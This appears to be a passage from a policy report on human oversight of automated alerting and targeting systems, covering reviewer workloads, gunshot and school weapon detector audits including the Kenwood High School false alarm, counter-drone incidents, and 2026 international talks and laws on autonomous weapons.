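- Seconds per item: how long a reviewer spends on each target.
- Items per reviewer: how many targets one person handles in a shift.
- Access to the underlying data: whether the reviewer can examine the original images and reports, including their dates.
- Rejection rate: the share of proposed targets that reviewers refuse, compared with the share that are wrong.
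- Who sets the threshold: the person who decides how strong the evidence must be before the software proposes a target.

The first two are linked. If n reviewers each work h hours on T targets, and k of them must look at every target, the average time is:

seconds per review = 3,600 × n × h / (k × T)

The opening strikes on Iran involved about 1,000 targets. If reviewers worked three 12-hour days and five people looked at each target, each review would have lasted under nine minutes with 20 reviewers, or almost an hour and a half with 200. The checks could therefore have been hurried or fairly thorough, and determining which would require the number of reviewers and their logs.

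| | Maven | Lavender | Gospel | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per item | No public figure | About 20, according to one officer; the military disputes the account | No public figure | No public figure |
| Items per reviewer | No public figure | Dozens a day, according to the same officer | No public figure | No public figure |
| Access to underlying data | Users can view imagery, but the 2019 observations on Minab were in a separate system | Disputed | Unclear | Varies; some crews have live drone video |
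| Rejection rate | No public figure | No public figure | No public figure | No public figure |
| Who sets the threshold | Unclear | Commanders, according to the officers | Unclear | Unclear |

The missing rejection rates matter most because they are the closest measure of what reviewers do. Even published rates would need careful interpretation. The Israeli military said on its website in 2023 that Gospel's goal was a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. A match in every case could mean that the software was always right or that people always agreed with it.

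An armed force could check whether its reviewers catch errors by adding test records that they should reject to its target lists, much as airports test baggage screeners by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans. Some records would describe former military sites that had become schools or clinics. Staff would keep all the test records out of the strike order, whatever the reviewers decided. If reviewers approved most of them, commanders could learn that the review was failing before it let a real error through.

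## Gunshot, weapon and drone detection in civilian security

Civilian agencies publish some of the figures that armed forces withhold. In several US cities and school districts, officials have counted the alerts from gunshot and weapon detectors and compared them with what police or school staff then found.

### How microphones locate a gunshot

ShotSpotter, the best-known US gunshot detector, uses microphones on city streets. EFF (2021), a digital-rights group critical of the system, says it combines artificial intelligence with human "acoustic experts".

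The location comes from differences in arrival time. Suppose someone fires a gun 250 metres from one microphone, 427 metres from a second and 492 metres from a third. At 343 metres per second, the sound reaches the second microphone 0.52 seconds after the first, and the third 0.71 seconds after the first. The software doesn't know when the gun went off, so it uses only the differences:

dᵢ − d₁ = c(tᵢ − t₁)

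Here dᵢ is the distance from the shot to microphone i, tᵢ is the arrival time there and c is the speed of sound. The second microphone's delay places the shot on a curve of points that are 177 metres nearer to the first microphone than to the second. The third microphone's delay gives another curve, and the shot lies where the two cross.

A timing error of a hundredth of a second changes the calculated difference between two microphones' distances from a shot by only 3.4 metres. But an echo that travels an extra 100 metres arrives 0.29 seconds late, so software that treated it as the direct sound would misplace the shot. Agreement between the microphones is good evidence of where a bang came from, but it does little to show that the bang was a gunshot, because they would also agree on the location of a firework.

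Software classifies the sound as a gunshot, a firework or something else. The company's staff listen to the recording and confirm or reject the classification, usually within about a minute. If they confirm a gunshot, the police receive its location and a dispatcher can send a patrol.

### Chicago's 50,000 alerts

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *OIG Finds That ShotSpotter Alerts Rarely Lead to Evidence* (2021) reported the best-known audit. According to PBS, reviewers confirmed just over 50,000 alerts as probable gunshots between January 2020 and May 2021, and police found evidence of a gun-related crime in about 4,500 of those cases. The Hill's *ShotSpotter technology does little stop gun crime* puts the share at 9.1 percent and adds that only 1,056 alerts (2 percent) appeared to lead directly to an investigatory stop, in which officers briefly detain someone on suspicion.

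ShotSpotter claimed 97 percent accuracy, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Accuracy of ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection in Question* (2021). The company's figure counts an alert as correct unless the police report an error, while the inspector general's figure counts an alert as successful only if officers found and recorded evidence.

An alert without evidence may still have been a real gunshot. The shooter may have left before the patrol arrived, a revolver doesn't eject its cartridge cases, and officers can miss a cartridge case on a dark street. They may also have found evidence and filed it under a different incident. The inspector general complained that police record-keeping obstructed a meaningful analysis. Police had recorded an outcome for only 41,830 of the 50,176 alerts, a total Rogers reported for NBC Chicago, and they found evidence in about 11 percent of those 41,830. The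 full audit, *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), presents its statistics as descriptive and makes no recommendations.

A 2024 audit by New York City's comptroller separated unfounded gunshot alerts from those police could not settle. Of 940 alerts in June 2023, police confirmed 122 as shootings (13 percent), judged 47 unfounded (5 percent) and could not settle the other 771 (82 percent). If police classified the settled cases correctly, between 13 and 95 percent of the alerts were real gunshots. Narrowing that range would take thorough searches after a random sample of alerts. Test shots at known places and times would not narrow it, because they can show only how many real gunshots the microphones miss.

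Studies of ShotSpotter's effects avoid this problem by measuring crime and police response times directly. Mitchell Doucette and colleagues (2021) compared 68 large US counties between 1999 and 2016 and found that the system had no significant effect on firearm homicides. Michael Topper and Toshio Ferrazares found that after Chicago districts adopted it, officers took about a minute longer to set out for urgent emergency calls and nearly two minutes longer to arrive, which they attribute to the time officers spent on alerts. In the review condition, F should therefore include harm to callers who wait while a patrol investigates a false alarm. Chicago stopped using the system in September 2024.

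False alarms can also affect later decisions. The Chicago Office of Inspector General found evidence that the technology had changed how some officers perceived and dealt with people in areas with frequent alerts. If the software keeps mistaking noise from a building site for gunfire, officers may come to regard the neighbourhood as violent and stop more people there.

### Weapon detectors in schools

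Baltimore County, Maryland, uses software from Omnilert to look for guns in images from its school cameras. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports figures from the state's inspector general for education, who investigated the system in November 2025. Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96 percent of the objects that the software flagged. Of the alerts it forwarded to the school system over two years, fewer than 1 percent required notifying the police. For every 10,000 flags, the service therefore forwarded about 400, of which fewer than four required notifying the police.

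If nearly all the flags were harmless, the monitoring service rejected about 96 percent of false alarms, more than in any of the laboratory experiments. This is encouraging, but many of the flags may have been easy to dismiss. The figures can't be used to estimate a, the share of true alarms that reviewers reject, because nobody has published a count of real guns that reviewers dismissed.

Lawyers for students suing the county say that more than 99 percent of the alerts were false positives. Matthews points out that this doesn't follow from the inspector general's figures, because some alerts involved replica guns or other objects that deserved a closer look. One of the lawyers told WMAR-2 News (*Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*) that the county has 12 false positives a day. Even at that rate, each camera would average only one about every 19 months, and they would occur daily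 because there are 7,000 cameras.

If the same rate applies here, the 12 alerts forwarded each day are 4 percent of all flags, and the service reviews about 300 flags a day. The county allocated $560,000 a year for the service, so review costs roughly $5 per flag.

The separate Baltimore City school district uses walk-through scanners made by Evolv. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports that 27 high schools process 14,000 entries each morning and that about 30 percent set off an alert. Staff at an average school therefore deal with about 156 alerts before lessons start, nearly all caused by items like laptops and drink containers. The scanners detected no weapons in one school year and one BB gun in the next.

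A school official said the scanners seemed to deter pupils from bringing weapons. The scanners might also be missing some, as the US Federal Trade Commission has alleged Evolv scanners did in several schools. Staff could check by sending test weapons through, much as airports test their screening with images of weapons. Without such tests, staff cannot tell whether a year with no weapons found is due to deterrence or to missed weapons.

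Omnilert faces a similar allegation over a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025. An injured student claims in a lawsuit that the software was running but did not identify the attacker's handgun before he fired, and that the company had not adequately disclosed the software's limits relating to camera placement, lighting and distance. No court has ruled on the claim.

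### The cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, four teenagers were waiting for a ride home outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County. One of them, 16-year-old Taki Allen, had been eating a bag of Doritos. The timeline below comes mainly from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). The dispatch time comes from the students' legal complaint, which International Business Times UK reported in *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

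| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert, which its own monitors have approved |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a county police officer review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 | The police dispatch officers |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives |

The first officer arrived 17 minutes after the cancellation. Officers pointed guns at the students, handcuffed them and searched them, but found no weapon.

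The software gave a 90 percent probability that a gun was present, according to the complaint. Since fewer than one in a hundred forwarded alerts needed police, either very few alerts score that high or the scores are badly calibrated. Omnilert's monitors made the same mistake as the software. A company spokesman told The Baltimore Banner (*Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*) that the image still looks like a gun to most people. Allen, who saw the image that night, disagreed. The state investigators attributed the alert to the position and angle of his hand as well as the object in it.

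The three officials then corrected the mistake within two minutes, but their cancellation took effect only inside the Omnilert system. Under the county's procedure, police respond if safety staff validate an alert and take no action if they cancel it. But the system had also sent the alert to other people "for awareness purposes". According to The Baltimore Banner, fifteen people received it, ten of them in the police department. Nothing in the procedure prevented any of them from making a phone call about the alert, even after it was cancelled.

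The principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. State investigators found that zooming in on a phone could cause a user to miss the cancellation message. The principal told them she noticed it only after speaking with police, who said they had already cleared the grounds. The students' lawyer says she overrode the cancellation, which would mean she knew about it, but the complaint alleges only that she failed to acknowledge the message. No court has yet decided what happened.

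Staff may also have been unclear about the rules. A spokeswoman first said the principal had followed protocol, then clarified that administrators are expected to contact the central safety office directly. The school system said principals had received training before the system went live, but investigators could not verify this because nobody supplied attendance records.

The alert began as an image that trained staff had rejected, but it reached the precinct as a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. A dispatcher could easily mistake that report for a new witness sighting, although the principal had relied on the same image as the three reviewers. This was another case of one observation reaching decision-makers twice. According to the lawsuit, the responding officers had the picture but did not look at it before drawing their guns.

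After the incident, the superintendent said that people have to verify a threat before police respond. CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* quotes her as saying that the program "did what it was supposed to do". Someone reviewed the alert at every stage, and the most important review was fast and correct, but it failed because a police response could start without it. Omnilert now says that a cancelled alert "must stay canceled".

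To avoid sending officers to a cancelled alert, the dispatcher could check with the safety office before responding to any alert from the system. Every copy of the image could also be marked as cancelled, although existing screenshots would remain unmarked. State investigators recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts and using the Omnilert app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the same format. But a cancellation shouldn't prevent a principal from calling the police about a gun she has seen herself, since the reviewers who cancel alerts can be wrong. A dispatcher could ask whether the caller has seen anything besides the image.

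The state investigators found no bias in the software. Allen's grandfather believes race played a part, and questions whether the principal would have called the police about white students. Testing the software can't answer that question, because it was the principal who called them.

### Border towers and drones

Border towers combine sensors more fully than these systems do. According to a 2020 description by US Customs and Border Protection, the towers it buys from the defence company Anduril use radar to detect movement, turn a camera towards it, and use software to classify what the camera shows, all without an operator. The tower then alerts a Border Patrol agent, and people decide whether to send anyone.

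The camera addresses a problem with older equipment. In 2005, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that more than 90 percent of responses to alerts from ground sensors on the US borders were to false alarms, set off by things like animals, trains and local traffic. Cameras at the time did not automatically turn towards a triggered sensor. A similar count for the newer towers would show how much the added camera and classifier help.

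Counter-drone systems at airports and stadiums often combine radar, radio receivers and cameras. A bird may look like a drone on radar. A radio receiver can detect the link between a drone and its pilot, but not a drone that flies a programmed route without transmitting. Software can automatically detect and track a drone and point the camera at it.

The law restricts how organisations may respond to a detected drone, because jamming can disrupt other radio users and a falling drone can injure people. In the United States, only a few federal departments could jam or shoot down drones until December 2025, when Congress extended the power to trained state and local police. The law specifies which organisations may act, but each must still decide who gives the order in a particular case.

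Two incidents in Texas in February 2026 show how counter-drone operations can go wrong even between federal agencies. In the first, the Federal Aviation Administration abruptly closed the airspace over El Paso and reopened it within hours. The transportation secretary blamed an incursion by drug cartels' drones, but unnamed officials told news organisations that border officers had used a military anti-drone laser without the FAA's agreement and fired it at a party balloon. About two weeks later, members of Congress said that the military had used a laser to shoot down a drone belonging to Customs and Border Protection. The agencies said in a joint statement that the military had acted against a seemingly threatening drone in military airspace.

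If the members of Congress were right, the sensors in the second incident had correctly detected a drone. The military needed to know whose drone it was, and the border agency could have told them. As with the US jets returning to their carrier in the Red Sea, better detection would not have supplied the missing information.

### When nobody answers

The table shows what would happen under each arrangement described above if the responsible person did nothing.

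| System | Who has to act | Result if that person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| ShotSpotter | A company reviewer, then a police dispatcher | No patrol goes, unless someone calls the police |
| Omnilert in Baltimore County | School safety staff | No police response under the procedure, but the image stays on other people's phones |
| Evolv scanner | Staff at the door | The student walks in |
| Border tower | A Border Patrol agent | The people or vehicles continue on their way |
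| Counter-drone system with an operator | Someone with legal authority to jam or shoot | The drone keeps flying |

All five systems take no action against the threat if nobody answers. This is tolerable for gunshot detection, because residents may call the police anyway, but less tolerable when there is a gunman at a school. As an alternative, Omnilert advertises software that verifies a detection, then automatically locks doors, notifies police and sends alerts.

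If the system had notified police automatically, the Kenwood reviewers would have had very little time to cancel the response. Officers arrived two minutes after the dispatch at 7:21, and the reviewers took up to two minutes to cancel. If police had set out at 7:04, the cancellation could have reached them just as they reached the students. A school could still automate some steps, such as locking doors, which is easier to reverse than an armed response, although a locked door can leave students outside with a gunman.

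### What carries over to defence

Of this evidence, the Kenwood failure applies most directly to military systems because it did not depend on the sensor or the threat. The US missile alert of June 1980 also kept escalating after officers had rejected the warning. A military commander can look for the same weakness by cancelling an alert during an exercise and identifying everyone who could still act on the original message.

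The error rates apply much less well to missile systems. Thousands of civilian alerts provide a larger sample than a handful of shootdowns, but for most of the gunshot alerts, nobody confirmed whether a gun was fired. Police can also send a patrol to check, which a missile crew can't do. The gunshot detectors use only microphones and the school systems use only cameras, so their records contain little evidence about sensor fusion.

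People try to evade civilian detectors, for example by hiding a gun under a coat, but few have the means to study a detector and feed it false signals. A military opponent may have the equipment and a reason to do so. In Baltimore County, reviewers could dismiss 96 percent of flags partly because nobody was designing harmless objects to look like guns.

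## What governments have agreed, and the lessons of the autonomous weapons talks

Baltimore County had a procedure for who could act on an alert. National governments have also written rules about human control, mostly for weapons that select their own targets. These texts show what the states that build such weapons will accept and where governments disagree, but not how well people supervise machines.

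### The US directive

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, rewritten in 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for the Geneva weapons talks, the US government said that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that judgment doesn't require manual control. A commander could therefore satisfy the directive by deciding carefully where and when to switch on an automatic gun.

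The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before the armed forces field them, but it doesn't ban any type. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. They check, among other things, that the weapon can stay within the commander's limits on time and area. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

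Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this review, including semi-autonomous weapons, the supervised defences of crewed ships and staffed bases described earlier, similar defences for uncrewed vehicles, and devices such as jammers that use non-lethal means against equipment. A port gun that fired automatically at incoming missiles while an operator watched would probably be exempt, but it would need the review if it were left running unattended.

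A directive is internal policy, so a defence secretary can change it without Congress. ARI, a US policy group, wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon engages a target. Commanders could waive this minimum, and it would not apply to time-critical defences. People in the nine-country survey had more time, seven or ten seconds, to identify a single aircraft. Since the proposal excludes the fastest threats, a longer minimum would often have little downside.

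### The experts' text of September 2026

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to draft "elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report by consensus on 5 September 2026. The text is non-binding, as Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* explains.

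According to a UN machine transcript, the chair put on record before the adoption that the group understood its definition of these weapons to depend on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The chair also distinguished a specific group of targets that people have chosen from a class of targets within which the machine selects. An officer who marks three boats sailing together for the gun to fire at has chosen the group himself. If he instead tells the gun to fire at any fast boat that night, the gun selects the boats, and the definition covers it.

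The wording on the human role changed during the talks. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a working draft, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and addressed automation bias. When the chair presented the adopted report, he spoke of how "such control and human judgment is exercised", according to the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, another machine transcript. In the chair's wording, "human" describes the judgment but no longer clearly describes the control, so on a literal reading software could supply the control. Human Rights Watch (2026) had asked for wording in which "human" applied to both.

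Other provisions disappeared in the final days. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists the deletions, which include references to design and development, ethical considerations, and predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It attributes the weakening to states including Russia and the United States. The adopted text still restricts weapons that can't comply with the law of armed conflict. According to the chair, it also requires that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects.

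The final text also covers only the law of armed conflict, whereas the draft had referred to international law as a whole. By contrast, the UN General Assembly resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (December 2025) affirms that human rights law also applies to autonomous weapons. The difference matters for police and border forces, because the law of armed conflict doesn't govern what they do in peacetime.

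### Who wants a treaty

By September, 76 states had backed the start of negotiations on a treaty, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties, or 55 percent. In October, 163 states voted in the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, for a resolution that called for negotiating an instrument. The resolution may have drawn more support partly because states could vote for it without accepting that the instrument should be binding.

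More than 95 countries supported a treaty at the convention's Review Conference in November, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, cited by the Turkish news outlet Anews. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, puts the number at about 100 and names the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents.

These three governments have broadly similar reasons. The United States and Russia prefer national guidelines, and the United States sought flexibility on how people exercise judgment. Russia told a preparatory meeting that existing law fully applies to weapons that use AI and that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions. It accepts that human control matters but wants each state to choose the form that control takes. Israel has long argued in the talks that existing law is sufficient.

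The International Committee of the Red Cross recommends a treaty with two main limits. It would ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and restrict the rest to "military objectives by nature" (ICRC, 2026). A tank or an incoming missile is military by nature, but a fishing boat packed with explosives is a military objective only because of how someone is using it. Under this rule, the gun on the quay could fire automatically at missiles but would need a person's decision before it fired at a small boat. The arguments from law and responsibility support a similar division.

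The Review Conference ended early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed one. The convention works by consensus, so a single objection could stop it. The parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press story. The experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol.

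Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", according to Anews. The Red Cross regretted the lack of an immediate mandate for a binding treaty. The agreed mandate commits the parties to working on an instrument rather than only holding a general discussion. But the governments that opposed a treaty in 2026 can block one in 2028 under the same rule.

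### Nuclear pledges and the EU's AI Act

Promises about nuclear weapons are shorter and have attracted less opposition. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

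The two promises cover different steps. A missile warning informs a nuclear decision, so the 2022 pledge arguably requires people to control critical parts of the warning process. The US-Chinese statement covers only the decision itself. A president who ordered retaliation after software reported a false attack would still have kept that promise. Neither promise gives other governments a way to check compliance.

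For civilian systems, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act legally requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of the danger of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Awareness may help a little, since people in the hiring experiment checked more after hearing that the AI could make mistakes.

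When software identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The second check adds little protection if both people rely on the same misleading evidence.

The Act's high-risk list includes software that dispatches emergency services, so a gunshot detector that sent police could qualify. But the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It could therefore apply to a boat detector bought by a port's police but not to a separate version bought by a navy. According to The National Law Review, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

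| Text | Legal force | What people must control | Does it cover a system that only raises alerts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Internal policy | The use of force, to an "appropriate" level | No |
| Geneva experts' text, 2026 | None | The use of autonomous weapons | No |
| US, British and French pledge, 2022 | Political promise | Actions that inform or carry out nuclear decisions | Arguably, for nuclear warning |
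| US-Chinese statement, 2024 | Political promise | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding, from December 2027 at the earliest | High-risk civilian AI while in use | Yes, if it is on the high-risk list |

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also try to impose limits by contract. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons, in a dispute that also concerned mass surveillance of Americans. According to ARI, the Pentagon wanted to keep the models' full capabilities available. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued the administration in March.

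Each side had a reasonable concern. An armed force can't easily plan operations around software whose supplier may object to a lawful use, and elected governments have a better claim than companies to decide how a country fights. But Anthropic could argue that it knew the weaknesses of its models, and that no statute set the limit it wanted.

The company's limit also didn't cover most of the targeting process. ARI cites reports that US forces used Claude through Maven in the war with Iran during the dispute. In that role the model supported people who chose targets, which a ban on fully autonomous weapons doesn't prevent. A limit in one company's contract also doesn't help if the customer can buy a similar model without that limit from another company.

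### Limits on area, time and target

One lesson of the talks for systems that only raise alerts is that people can exercise control by setting limits in advance as well as by approving each step. States have already accepted part of this idea. The experts' 2023 report recommended limiting the types of target and the duration and geographical scope of an operation, and training operators, according to the summary in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

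States still disagree about whether limits set in advance are enough without a later approval. In 2025 the chair asked delegations whether people could exercise control indirectly, before a weapon selects its target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Türkiye joined the consensus in September 2026 on the understanding that the text doesn't require constant direct control and permits autonomous functions within limits that a person has already authorised.

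Limits can make automatic alerts more reliable, as closing an area did in the earlier port example. Suppose the port let its software call the police automatically only about fast craft in a closed zone at night. If 1,000 harmless contacts a year and nine of the year's ten threats met those conditions, about 46 percent of a single sensor's calls would concern real threats. An operator would still have to watch for the tenth threat, and an attacker who learned the limits could arrive by day.

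Automatic alerts also need limits that guns don't, because people can forward an alert anywhere. At the school in Baltimore County, a cancelled image stayed on other people's phones. Whoever authorises automatic alerts should therefore decide who receives them and when they expire.

### Control during design and testing

Much of an operator's control depends on decisions engineers made years earlier. The US directive reflects this by requiring a review before development starts. In Geneva in August 2026, the ICRC argued for keeping the draft's requirements for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. It linked them to the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks, because a commander must be able to foresee an attack's effects to limit them.

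The objections were partly technical. According to a UN machine transcript, one delegation said in a debate on 2 September that terms such as "predictable" and "explainable" have separate technical meanings. It thought a weapon needs to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgment. This is a sensible standard, since no weapon is perfectly predictable. States could have written it into the text, but they removed the terms altogether.

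Deleting the words doesn't remove the engineering problem, which is just as serious for a system that fires no weapons. By the time a port officer starts his watch, designers have set the alarm threshold and decided whether relayed reports count twice and how visible a cancellation will be. He can't change these choices while on watch. If the display doesn't show the age of a track, he can't take it into account, however much authority he has.

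ARI proposes that suppliers of military AI document their tests, training data and known failures before the Pentagon awards a contract. A port could ask for the same, plus the share of alarms expected to be true in its own traffic and the results of tests in which one cause fooled several sensors. A supplier may not have these figures, but the port would then know before buying the system that nobody had measured them.

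### The gap between weapons and decision support

A rule that applies only to weapons does not cover software that helps people decide what to attack. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compare autonomous weapons with this decision support software in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. They write that autonomous weapons operate only when a mission is under way, while decision support can also help choose targets beforehand and assess the damage afterwards.

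Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems also cause harm in different ways. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter attacks unless something stops it, while the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person accepts the result and acts on it. How much protection this provides depends on how often people catch such mistakes. In the laboratory experiments, the rate ranged from about a third to more than nine in ten.

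One machine can belong to both categories. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the Patriot, which has manual and automatic modes. They conclude that policymakers may have to classify such systems by how people use them. The Geneva definition avoids this problem because it is based on what a system can do, so a Patriot would presumably fall under it in either mode. But software that can only recommend targets falls outside the definition, even if an officer approves every recommendation within seconds.

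Blanchard and Bruun describe three options for governments: add decision support to the existing talks on autonomous weapons, start separate talks, or take no specific approach. The first option would build on years of work on human control, but it would also add another source of disagreement among states that are already divided over weapons. Separate talks could address problems such as automation bias directly, though they would need diplomats' time and political interest. Taking no specific approach would require the least effort but would leave the gap in governance.

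None of these options would necessarily cover an alerting system. Blanchard and Bruun deal with targeting software, but a false alert can send out armed police or alarm a neighbouring state even when nobody is choosing a target. A rule for alerting systems would have to be based on the actions an alert can set off, whatever the designers call the system.

### Agreement on undefined words

States often reach agreement by leaving the central term undefined. The United States can support "appropriate" judgment because it decides what is appropriate. In September 2026, governments that want a ban on some weapons and governments that want no new rules all accepted the phrase "control and human judgment". Austria took the agreed elements as a basis for negotiating a treaty, while Türkiye stated for the record that the same words create no new legal standard and should not lead to a binding instrument.

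The December 2025 draft said that states "shall refrain" from making or transferring weapons that can't comply with the law of armed conflict. The chair deleted this paragraph. According to the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine transcript of the session on 3 September, he did so because some delegations rejected "shall" for sounding like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. He suggested that future negotiators might return to the paragraph.

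Deciding by consensus also favoured the states most willing to leave without a text. At the March session, Belgium had warned against deleting paragraphs to reach consensus (Varella 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). On 3 September, Switzerland called the revised draft a minimum basis, and Brazil said that further dilution would be untenable. States then deleted more text, and neither Switzerland nor Brazil blocked the result.

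Vague wording can be worthwhile even though it postpones a dispute, because without it there might have been no text at all. Russia and the United States would have accepted even less. Supporters could instead write a stricter treaty in another forum, as governments did with anti-personnel mines in 1997. Stop Killer Robots has suggested the General Assembly. Such a treaty could define human control precisely, but the states that object most would probably not join.

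The people who run an alerting system gain much less from vagueness because they can't postpone the dispute for long. Suppose a port authority and the local police agree that "a person will verify every alert". The port authority may mean that someone glances at the screen, while the police assume that someone has checked a second sensor. They could sign the agreement without noticing the difference, but they would discover it at the first serious alarm, with a patrol already on its way and perhaps four minutes to settle what "verify" means.
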